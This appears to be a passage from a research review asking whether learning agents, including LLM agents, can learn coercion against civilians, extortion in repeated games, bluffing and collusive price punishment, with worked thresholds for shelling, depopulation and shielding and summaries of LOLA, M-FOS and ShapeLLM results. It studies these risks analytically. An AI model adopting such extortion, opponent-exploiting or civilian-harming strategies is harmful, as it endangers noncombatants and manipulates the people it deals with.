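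The delay depends on how much the enemy has stored. With the same loss and gain as before, if the enemy force runs short after ten steps, the attack is worthwhile at γ above about 0.85, an effective horizon of about seven steps. If its stores last fifty steps, the threshold is 0.968, the same as for a government that took fifty steps to concede. A harm that works physically can therefore still require foresight. In Leibo and colleagues' apple-gathering experiment, far-sighted agents also learned brute force more readily than short-sighted ones.

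In the Second Anglo-Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army fought guerrillas by burning farms and moving civilians into camps. Downes, in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, uses British strategy in that war to ask when indiscriminate violence can defeat an insurgency. He points out that some governments have won while using indiscriminate violence, although much of the literature holds that violence against noncombatants alienates the population unless it is selective.

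### Emptying an area where fighters hide

Mao compared guerrillas to fish that swim in the sea of the people, and a government can try to defeat them by attacking the population they depend on. In *Draining the Sea*, Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) tested whether this strategy explains why some wars involve the intentional killing of large numbers of civilians, using data on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other kinds of war. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the local population actively supported the guerrillas or when the insurgency was a major military threat to the regime.

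They argue that guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often rely on local civilians for logistical support, so a government has a strong incentive to attack the civilians instead. On this explanation, the killing is instrumental and can work without any concession from the guerrillas. But the correlation with popular support fits equally well with the possibility that killing some supporters could frighten the rest into withholding food and shelter. The killing would then work by changing decisions, and it would be coercive harm if those supporters count as part of the adversary.

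The study also provides little evidence about how short-sighted an agent could be and still use mass killing, because the regimes that used it had officers who could plan months ahead. Valentino and colleagues describe it as "a calculated military strategy".

Kalyvas (2004), in *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars*, questions whether popular support for insurgents causes mass killing. He was reviewing Valentino's book *Final Solutions*, which makes a similar argument about guerrilla wars. State violence may drive civilians to support the insurgents, in which case the killing causes the support. Alternatively, support and killing may both depend on who controls the territory, which would make the link between them spurious. Both problems could affect the statistical study, since it also uses popular support to explain mass killing.

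Cederman and colleagues (2020) provide evidence that violence against civilians can cause rebellion. They found that when a state targeted civilians from an ethnic group, armed groups linked to it were more likely to start a civil war in later years. The effect was larger for groups that had not rebelled before. The correlation that Valentino and colleagues found may therefore overstate how far popular support leads regimes to kill. They could still be right about the direction of causation, since a threatened regime might kill civilians and thereby strengthen the threat.

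Kalyvas also doubts the records of civil wars. Most observers stay in cities, while most of the fighting happens in the countryside, and his own research in Greece found massacres that no history had recorded. Civilians are also hard to tell from fighters, because the same person may fight one day and farm soon afterwards. Both problems seem likely to be worst in guerrilla wars. Unrecorded massacres would make mass killing look rarer there than it was, while counting part-time fighters as civilians would make it look more common.

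Krcmaric (2018) challenges this more directly in *Varieties of civil war and mass killing*. Using newer data on how each side fought and a more detailed dataset of mass killing, he found that mass killing was more likely to begin in conventional civil wars than in guerrilla wars. He gives two reasons to expect this. A government fighting guerrillas may do better by protecting civilians, who can then tell its soldiers where the fighters are, and conventional armies can be especially deadly to people in their path. The deaths in the second case may be closer to incidental harm than to "draining the sea", which means killing civilians to deprive guerrillas of their support.

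*Does Warfare Matter* (2017) finds instead that irregular civil wars produce more civilian victimisation than conventional ones. Both findings could be true, because victimisation over a whole war is a different outcome from the onset of mass killing. The period studied may also affect the result. Data that begin in 1945 leave out most colonial conquests, whereas *Civilized Barbarism* introduces a dataset of 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003. It argues that settlers can intensify violent competition over land and labour until it becomes "eliminationist". An attacker that wants the land benefits as soon as the people living there are gone.

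The claim about learning agents depends less on which kind of war involves the most mass killing than on whether removing a population can benefit an attacker even if the opponent concedes nothing. Valentino and colleagues' explanation makes such a benefit plausible, and none of the objections rules it out.

### When foresight discourages harm

Suppose emptying a village costs the agent 5 and then saves it 1 per step, starting with the next step, because enemy fighters have lost their cover. The agent finds this worthwhile if

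γ/(1 − γ) > 5,

which means γ above about 0.83, or an effective horizon of six steps. Now suppose that relatives of the villagers join the enemy, and from step 100 onwards they cost the agent 3 per step. An agent with an effective horizon of twenty steps hardly notices the change. Beyond a horizon of about 86 steps, the later losses outweigh the savings and the agent leaves the village alone.

Evidence from insurgencies suggests that such a backlash is realistic. *One for All*, which covers insurgent organisations active between 1946 and 2008, argues that collective violence by the state brings them surges of new recruits. This influx can also make an organisation more likely to split, so the attacker might eventually recover some of its losses. Cederman and colleagues found that state violence made an existing conflict more likely to continue, though the effect came largely from first-time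 ethnic civil wars and did not appear in recurring ones. An article in Military Strategy Magazine quotes a theorist of guerrilla warfare who thought no measure "more self-defeating than collective punishment".

Mass killing can sometimes benefit the attacker in the long run. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) discusses a study by Uzonyi and Hanania of all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They found that mass killing during a war tended to lengthen the peace that followed, which they explain by saying that the opposition had less opportunity to fight again. Mass killing after a war made a return to fighting more likely. A very far-sighted agent might therefore find a reason to kill that an agent with a moderate planning horizon would miss. Lengthening an agent's horizon could make depopulation more or less attractive, depending on which further consequences the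 agent then considers.

### What a learner would need

No experiment has trained agents to adopt any of these harms, so the last column of the table is an inference from the examples above. The horizons in it depend on the losses and gains.

| Harm | Delay of the payoff | Dependence on the adversary's decision | Least capable learner that could acquire it (reasoning, not experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
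| Using civilians as shields | None | Complete, since the enemy must choose to hold its fire | Model-free, γ = 0 |
| Blocking roads with displaced people | Hours | Partial, since crowds obstruct even an enemy willing to drive through them | Model-free, effective horizon of two or three steps |
| Destroying food or labour that supplies the enemy | Days to months, depending on stores | No concession needed, though the enemy may find other supplies | Model-free, about 7 steps if stores last ten steps and 32 if they last fifty |
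| Removing a population in which fighters hide | Cover disappears at once, but defeating the fighters may take years | None if removal exposes the fighters; if it works by fear, it depends on the surviving supporters | Model-free, about 6 steps |

These learners would have to try an action before they could learn to use it, so if a designer gave an agent no way to move civilians, it could not learn to block roads with them, however far ahead it planned. The designer would find it much harder to rule out parking a gun beside a house, because an agent has many innocent reasons to do that.

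The claim about learning agents therefore has to be narrower. Short-sighted agents may be unlikely to win slow concessions by hurting civilians, but that doesn't mean the harm they do is mostly incidental. Some non-coercive harm also requires foresight, since destroying a well-stocked enemy's food can take as much foresight as extracting a concession. An opponent model matters only where the payoff depends on the adversary's decision, so an agent without one could still burn crops or empty villages. Shielding is a problem even for the narrower claim, because its payoff depends on the adversary's decision, yet an agent could learn it from a running average without an opponent model.

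## Does coercion require a model of the adversary?

Shielding can work without an opponent model because the enemy commander is already reluctant to fire on villagers. A government that refuses to give up a road is harder to coerce, because the agent has to change what the government does. Some forms of coercion work without an opponent model, although the adversary-model condition requires one for changing the government's behaviour. Opponent models also differ in what they represent.

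### What an agent can know about its opponent

Suppose the agent shells the village whenever the government refuses to give up the road. If it treats the government as part of the environment, it learns how much reward tends to follow the shelling, just as it might learn how often rain closes the road. Researchers call such an agent a naive learner because it assumes that its opponent will keep behaving as it does now. An agent that predicts moves can forecast that the government will refuse after one day of shelling and concede after five. An agent that models beliefs or learning can forecast how the government's policy will change, for instance whether a month of shelling will persuade ministers that resistance is hopeless or make them refuse any deal.

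Predicting an opponent's moves can be enough to put pressure on it. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained agents to predict how another player would respond to each action they might take. The agents never saw the other player's rewards, so each estimated them by swapping the two players' places and applying its own estimate of the situation's value. An agent added the other player's estimated reward to its own expected reward when cooperating and subtracted it when punishing, so that punishment made hurting the other player part of its objective. A single agent that switched between the two policies at the right times got ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have exploited each other.

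These agents had no model of how the other player learned, but they relied on both players having the same actions and ranking the outcomes the same way. That assumption is reasonable in a symmetrical game, but it would be a poor one for an agent that has to work out whether a government cares about a particular village.

### Extortion with a memory of one round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, a player can make its cooperation depend on what the other has done, so it can threaten to withhold cooperation.

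Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can use this to claim an unfair share. Their extortioner, X, needs to remember only the last round. It chooses its probabilities of cooperating so that, however its opponent Y plays, the long-run average scores satisfy

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

Here P is the payoff for mutual defection, and X gains χ points above P for every point Y gains above it. If χ is 3, Y can raise its own score by one point only by raising X's by three.

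One strategy that achieves this with the usual payoffs is as follows.

| Outcome of a round | Chance that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9/13 | −4/13 | −4 |
| X cooperates, Y defects | 0 | −1 | −13 |
| X defects, Y cooperates | 7/13 | +7/13 | +7 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the last column is 13 times the number to its left. Over a long game, the changes in X's cooperation must average zero, because X cannot keep cooperating more and more often forever. So however Y plays, the last column must also average zero, which is the extortion equation with χ = 3.

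If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, where q = (9/13)q + (7/13)(1 − q), so q = 7/11. X then averages 41/11 (about 3.73) and Y averages 21/11 (about 1.91). X's average is 2.73 points above the payoff for mutual defection, three times Y's gain of 0.91. If Y never cooperates, both get 1. If Y cooperates at random in half the rounds, it gets about 1.52 and X gets about 2.56. A learner that makes small changes and keeps the ones that raise its score will therefore drift towards full cooperation. The abstract of *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* states more formally that an opponent that merely adapts does best by giving in.

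X does not need a theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what another player believes and wants, or even a prediction of Y's next move. But calculating X's probabilities requires knowing Y's payoffs, so designing the strategy takes some knowledge of what the adversary values, even if playing it does not.

The extortioner does need an opponent with some foresight. X starts by defecting and never cooperates after mutual defection, so Y has to cooperate first, which loses it a point. In the next round X cooperates with probability 7/13. If Y then defects, it can expect about 3.15 points instead of 1, a gain of about 2.15. Cooperating first is therefore worthwhile only if 2.15γ > 1, where γ is Y's discount factor, so γ has to exceed about 0.46. A more short-sighted opponent would defect throughout, and X would gain nothing from extortion.

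The victim, Y, can do better than give in if it has a theory of mind, as Press and Dyson argued in their abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). If Y understands that the extortioner, X, might change its strategy once extortion stops working, Y can refuse to cooperate until X offers better terms. The two are then playing something like the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In this game, a model of the adversary helps the victim resist and does little for the extortioner.

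### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested extortion on 60 biology students. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or who the opponent was. Thirty faced an extortionate program, which for 16 of them was the χ = 3 strategy in the table above. The other thirty faced generous programs, which gave them similar incentives to cooperate but were not designed to earn more than they did. Each point was worth ten cents, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed the data.

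The χ = 3 program earned 19.2 cents a round, compared with the roughly 37 cents it would have earned against a student who always cooperated. It earned more than its opponents, who made about 13 cents a round, but less than the two generous programs, which earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and in 67.7% against generous programs. A third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated during the last ten rounds.

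Hilbe and colleagues estimated that a student who cooperated 10% less often against the χ = 3 program lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. They interpreted this as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions. The students may not have known that they were resisting extortion, because the programs' bias showed only over many rounds. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Responding to the program's last move in this way could limit an extortioner's gains even if the victim had no theory of mind.

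People may give in more readily to a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. One possible reason is that people see no point in punishing a program that cannot change its strategy. If so, a government might concede sooner to an automated agent it believed to be inflexible than to a human commander.

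D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to take more than their opponents but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

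### Modelling how the opponent learns

Press and Dyson derived their strategies mathematically, but an agent can also learn to influence its opponent through opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns or adapts. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an early method that uses an explicit model of the opponent's learning.

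Let θ₁ and θ₂ be numbers that set the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁, on the assumption that θ₂ stays fixed. LOLA instead works out V₁ as it will be after the opponent has taken one naive learning step of its own. With one number per player, this gives the update

change in θ₁ = δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)],

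where δ and η are the two players' step sizes. A naive learner uses only the first term in the brackets. The second term multiplies how much the agent gains if the opponent's policy changes by how much the agent can make the opponent want to change it.

In an invented example, θ₁ is how readily the agent shells the village after a refusal, and θ₂ is how readily the government concedes. Shelling more readily lowers the agent's reward at a rate of 5, while the government conceding more readily raises it at a rate of 100. Shelling also makes conceding more attractive to the government, at a rate of 0.2. With η at 0.5, the brackets contain −5 + 0.5 × 100 × 0.2 = +5, so LOLA learns to shell more, while a naive learner would learn to shell less. If the government learns more slowly and η is 0.1, the total is −3, and LOLA also learns to shell less. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, so it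 undervalues pressure that takes many steps to work.

LOLA comes close to the strong form of the adversary-model condition. To calculate the second term, the agent needs to know or estimate the opponent's policy, learning rule and objective. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each copying the other's last move, while two naive learners usually learned to defect.

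A false model of the opponent can make coercion disastrous. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that LOLA quickly learned to force a naive learner to swerve by going straight, which earned it 0.94. When two LOLA agents met, they averaged −85.96, because each treated the other as a naive learner that would swerve, and both went straight.

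### A longer horizon in place of a model

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, needs no model of how the opponent learns. It treats a whole learning run as one long game in which each step is a complete episode of the original game. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy, and then M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next one. An ordinary model-free algorithm trains M-FOS to maximise its total reward over the whole run. If being harsh in early episodes teaches the opponent to cooperate more later, the later rewards can reinforce that harshness.

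Lu and colleagues ran each repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 of the opponent's updates. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the other player received −3. The table shows how three kinds of agent did against a naive learner.

| Agent | What it has about the opponent's learning | How much of that learning it looks ahead to | Its score | Naive learner's score |
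|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Nothing | None | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | An exact model of the next update | One update | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Experience of past runs, but no explicit model | 100 updates | −0.51 | −2.14 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had defected in every round, which would have guaranteed it at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and outright defection, and the opponent learned too slowly to adapt.

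Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and play the best response to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation, with a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion. Lu and colleagues believed M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this kind of strategy. The opponent knew M-FOS's next policy exactly but was still vulnerable because it took that policy as given and never tried to change it.

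Lu and colleagues suspected that M-FOS beat LOLA because it looked further ahead, but their comparison does not isolate the horizon, since the two methods also learn in different ways. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes shaping methods that explicitly model the other player's update from those that extend the agent's time horizon to cover several updates. So the two conditions for coercion, foresight and an adversary model, are partly substitutes. An agent with a long enough horizon can learn from reward how its opponent adapts, and an agent with a good model of the opponent's next update can shape the opponent with less foresight.

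The substitution is only partial. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS could see its opponent's current policy, which is more than any agent could see of a government. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coloured coins on a small grid, it had to rely on records of past play. It still averaged 44.26 against a standard learner, which averaged −24.62, while two standard learners playing each other averaged 4.25. M-FOS's neural network may also have developed an implicit model of how its opponents learn, which a rule against explicit opponent models would not cover. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, says only that M-FOS shapes opponents without explicit models.

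M-FOS also has to train repeatedly against opponents as they learn, which no real war allows. An opponent model could replace much of that experience, since the agent could try its threats on the model first. Without one, the agent would need a simulator that includes a reasonably accurate simulated government, and whoever built the simulator would have supplied the adversary model.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, say that LOLA and M-FOS both scale poorly beyond simple games. They use Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation, in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, and it favoured outcomes that were better for everyone. Advantage Alignment gives extra weight to actions that benefit the other player when the agent's own recent results have been better than expected. By the same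 formula, it gives extra weight to actions that hurt the other player when those results have been worse than expected. The agent can therefore learn to retaliate without looking ahead over the opponent's whole learning run, but it needs an estimate of what is good or bad for the opponent.

Much simpler agents can learn to punish too. Plain Q-learners, which only estimate the value of each action, have done so in pricing games.

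### Language models that shape each other

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS to language models under the name ShapeLLM. They trained pairs of copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated games by choosing single words or letters. The ordinary learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper played five such episodes in a row, kept a running count of past outcomes in its prompt, and updated only at the end, to maximise its reward over all 100 rounds.

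| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper if both cooperate | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The highest possible score in this version of the prisoner's dilemma was 4, so the shaper scored close to the maximum. Its opponent would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until it hardly cooperated at all. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, the shaper won almost every round. In the stag hunt, where both players do best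 by hunting together, the shaper led its opponent to that outcome. Shaping can therefore serve whatever goal the shaper is rewarded for.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper succeeded only because it had more information. They gave an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes within each episode, and it gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it seemed to benefit at first, but the advantage reversed when the opponent started from different habits. To succeed, the shaper also had to experience the opponent changing from one episode to the next.

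Both players used a discount factor of 1. Their horizons differed because the shaper's reward covered five episodes and the ordinary learner's only one.

These experiments used one small model and games with two choices. Larger models could also threaten and bargain in words, and in crisis simulations they may draw on a theory of mind learned from human writing. Garcia Segura and colleagues list larger models and natural-language interaction as open questions for shaping.

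### How two extortioners can end up cooperating

Weis and colleagues found that extortion could emerge without a special shaping algorithm. They trained sequence models, which choose each move based on the whole game so far, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents with randomly chosen strategies that depended only on the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from play.

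Under these conditions the agents learned to cooperate. To find out why, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against the simple opponents, and it learned to identify an opponent's strategy and adopt the best response within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by exploiting its readiness to adapt. Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

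The first agent became vulnerable because it learned to read its opponent. It inferred what its opponent was doing and chose its best response, as the best-responding opponent did against M-FOS. When Weis and colleagues told agents at the start whom they were facing, or trained them only against another learner, the agents ended up defecting. Predicting an opponent's moves can thus leave an agent open to exploitation, but understanding that the opponent might change under pressure gives it a reason to resist.

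### Civilians cannot push back

In all of these games, the player who is harmed also decides whether to give in. A victim of extortion can stop cooperating, which gives the extortioner a reason to lower its demands. When an agent shells a village to coerce a government, the villagers are harmed, but the government decides whether to give in. The villagers have no cooperation to withhold, so the pressure that led two extortioners to cooperate can operate only between the agent and the government.

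That pressure might still protect the villagers. If the government could shell villages on the agent's side, each might learn to spare the other's. But this restraint would depend on the government being able and willing to hurt other civilians, and it would disappear if either side lost that ability. The agent and the government might also reach terms that suited them both but left the village under fire.

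Refusal also works differently when someone else suffers for it. Hilbe and colleagues' students lost their own money when they punished an extortioner. But when a government holds out to punish the agent, much of the harm falls on the villagers, so the government may hold out for longer than they would choose. The shelling may continue for as long as the agent expects it to work.

Extortion can pay even when victims are only weaker than the extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than the others in their group, but the weaker players could still choose whether to cooperate. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for those who did not. Weaker players earned 16.1 cents if they faced an extortioner and 22.1 cents if they did not.

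Even if two learning agents would eventually settle into mutual restraint, they might have to learn extortion first, as Weis and colleagues' agents did. In a simulation, the agents lose points during this stage, but in a war, civilians would suffer much of the harm.

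## Can agents trained only by self-play learn to threaten and punish?

The agents that learned extortion in repeated games had unusual advantages, such as training over an opponent's whole learning run. Agents trained by ordinary self-play lack these advantages. Whether they can learn to threaten depends first on whether an agent can gain anything by threatening in the game.

### Threats and bluffs in zero-sum games

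In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a war worked like this and shelling a village lowered the agent's reward by 5. The government would gain 5 from the shelling, so it would have no reason to give anything up to stop it. If the shelling instead lowered the government's reward by 20, the agent would gain 20 and would not stop for a road worth 10. A road worth 30 would make the agent stop, but the government would lose 30 by handing it over and only 20 from the shelling.

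In a two-player zero-sum game, any deal that one side prefers to fighting on is worse for the other side than fighting on. A threat therefore cannot win a concession from an opponent that plays optimally, though it could work on one that misjudges its position. Coercion otherwise requires a mixed-motive game, in which some outcomes are bad for both sides.

The way a war game is scored limits what agents can learn from self-play. If designers score a simulated war only by territory, the simulated government loses nothing when villagers suffer, so an agent will learn that shelling them wins no concessions. If designers instead subtract civilian losses from the government's score and add them to the agent's, the game stays zero-sum, but the agent is rewarded for the suffering itself and would harm civilians whether or not this coerced the government.

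Agents do learn to deceive in zero-sum games. Suppose a poker pot holds 1, and a player who is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one can bet 1. If she bets only with the good hand, her opponent will learn to fold, and a bluff will then win the pot every time. If she always bets, her opponent will learn to call. At the balance point, she bluffs with half of her worthless hands, so one bet in three is a bluff and an opponent who risks 1 to win 2 breaks even by calling. Self-play pushes learners towards this balance using only their winnings as feedback.

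DeepNash, a program that the AI company DeepMind trained by model-free self-play, learned to bluff at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, without an explicit opponent model. Bluffing at poker and Stratego is evidence of learned deception but not of learned coercion. A bluff works only while the opponent doesn't know what the bluffer holds, whereas a threat to shell a village works best when the government knows exactly what will happen.

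### Price wars between learning algorithms

Firms that set prices are in a mixed-motive game. Two competitors do well if both charge high prices, but each can do better for a while by undercutting the other, and a price war hurts both. A firm might therefore deter undercutting by threatening a price war. Pricing simulations are the best-studied test of learned punishment, partly because researchers can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices in advance and inspect the finished strategies line by line. These simulations have no counterpart to the villagers, since customers benefit from a price war.

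Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners to set prices. Each algorithm kept a table that rated every price in every situation, defined by the two prices charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. Each period, the algorithm updated one entry by bootstrapping, using that period's profit and the best rating in the next situation. The discount factor γ was 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 periods. The algorithms tried random prices less and less often, and training ended once neither strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

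By the paper's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 0.41, but only until the rival reacts. If the rival reacted by charging the competitive price forever, undercutting would not pay as long as

0.41 − 0.337 < γ/(1 − γ) · (0.337 − 0.223),

which means γ above about 0.39. Deterrence is therefore possible at γ = 0.95, but the algorithms had to find it by trial and error.

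They ended up with prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, the average gain was about 85%. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm, after training, to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. The price war made the undercut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small undercut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that this further drop pointed to punishment, because prices that were simply returning to their earlier level would not have fallen first.

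They also varied the discount factor, γ. The gain fell smoothly as γ fell, reaching 16% at γ = 0.35, an effective horizon of about one and a half periods. That figure may overstate the collusion, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price could by itself produce a gain of almost 12%. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly, which Calvano and colleagues attributed to γ also changing how much weight new rewards get in the update.

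When the algorithms could not remember the previous period's prices, the gain was only slightly higher than the price grid alone would produce. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that models in which punishment schemes appear typically let the algorithms respond to an opponent's past prices. Remembering a rival's last price falls far short of modelling the rival, since the table contains nothing about what the rival wants or will do next. If Calvano and colleagues were right about the price wars, a learner needs some foresight and only a very short memory to acquire a deterrent threat, and does not need a model of its adversary.

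### What sets off a price war

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and confirmed the original result. When one learner was forced to undercut its rival, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then tested the frozen strategies in other ways.

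In one test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one algorithm in each pair to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival responded much as it had to an undercut. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs it lowered its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction to price rises. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule that reacts to every change can still deter undercutting, so the test does not rule out punishment. But such a rule would be poorly suited to coercion. An equivalent agent would shell the village when the government refused to give up the road, and shell it again when the government offered more than the agent had demanded. Schelling argued that an adversary has to understand which behaviour will end the violence, and the government in this example could not.

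The recovery after a price war is weak evidence too. Once the two tables are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, and there are only 225 pairs, so prices must eventually settle or cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of tables, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices after 70% of forced undercuts, though they took about 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained tables.

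Calvano and colleagues had noticed something similar. In 92% of their sessions, prices returned to their long-run levels from every starting point, which they took as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation after a deviation. The two papers largely agree on how the algorithms behave but disagree about the cause. Training evidently shaped the response, even if no part of the training was directed at undercutting, because random tables do not explain why the rival's price fell so far and so consistently.

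Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested how the trained algorithms responded to a threat. They wrote a scripted opponent that charged a high price until the algorithm undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. They started each game with both players at the high price, because from a random start the script would have treated the first price as an undercut. Of the 2,048 trained algorithms, 77% undercut this opponent within four periods, and none of those returned to cooperating with it.

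Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ran every algorithm against nine scripted opponents and measured prices on a collusion index, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. The average was 0.155, compared with 0.67 between training partners. It was 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the competitive price and only 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. They conclude that the algorithms have no working model of the opponent. These tests measure whether an algorithm recognises a threat, not whether it can make one. But an agent that cannot tell which opponents will punish it is unlikely to know which opponents its own punishments would deter.

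The algorithms' tables were large enough to represent a real threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing strategies into tables of the same size. One punished the opponent until it stopped undercutting, the other kept punishing it permanently, and both worked as intended.

### Deterring a single undercut

In the original test, the algorithm that undercuts returns immediately to its old strategy, whereas a more capable opponent would plan for the price war that follows. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore calculated the most profitable plan for each algorithm against its partner's fixed strategy, taking all the partner's reactions into account. This plan raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Both algorithms were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

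This seems to conflict with the earlier paper, in which Calvano and colleagues reported that their algorithms lost an average of only 0.2% by not responding optimally to each other, and that even a clever opponent could do little to exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation covered only single-step improvements from the usual prices, which would miss a plan that pays off over several steps. Differences in training explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until the strategies settled, as Calvano and colleagues had, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but 10.4% is still far larger than 0.2%.

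A threat with this weakness would stop an adversary that resisted once, suffered for it and gave up. A government that planned several moves ahead might find a way to resist that left it better off than giving in. Deterrence would then depend on how far ahead both the agent and the adversary planned, and an adversary that planned further ahead would be harder to deter.

The algorithms' collusion also depended heavily on the partners they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen algorithms from separate training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had tried the same pairing but let the algorithms keep learning. The algorithms' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

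### High prices without deterrence

If an algorithm keeps its price high when undercutting would be profitable, the threat of punishment can't be the reason. The algorithm may never have learned that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) analyses Q-learners whose tables start with every entry at zero. If both firms happen to charge the high price throughout exploration, the entry for that price rises, while the entry for undercutting stays at zero because neither firm has tried it. Once exploration ends, both firms charge the high price forever.

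Chica and colleagues proved that this can happen with a probability above zero, but the minimum they can guarantee is at most 1 in 50,625 for two firms and 15 prices. They also showed that the same process can lock firms into the competitive price.

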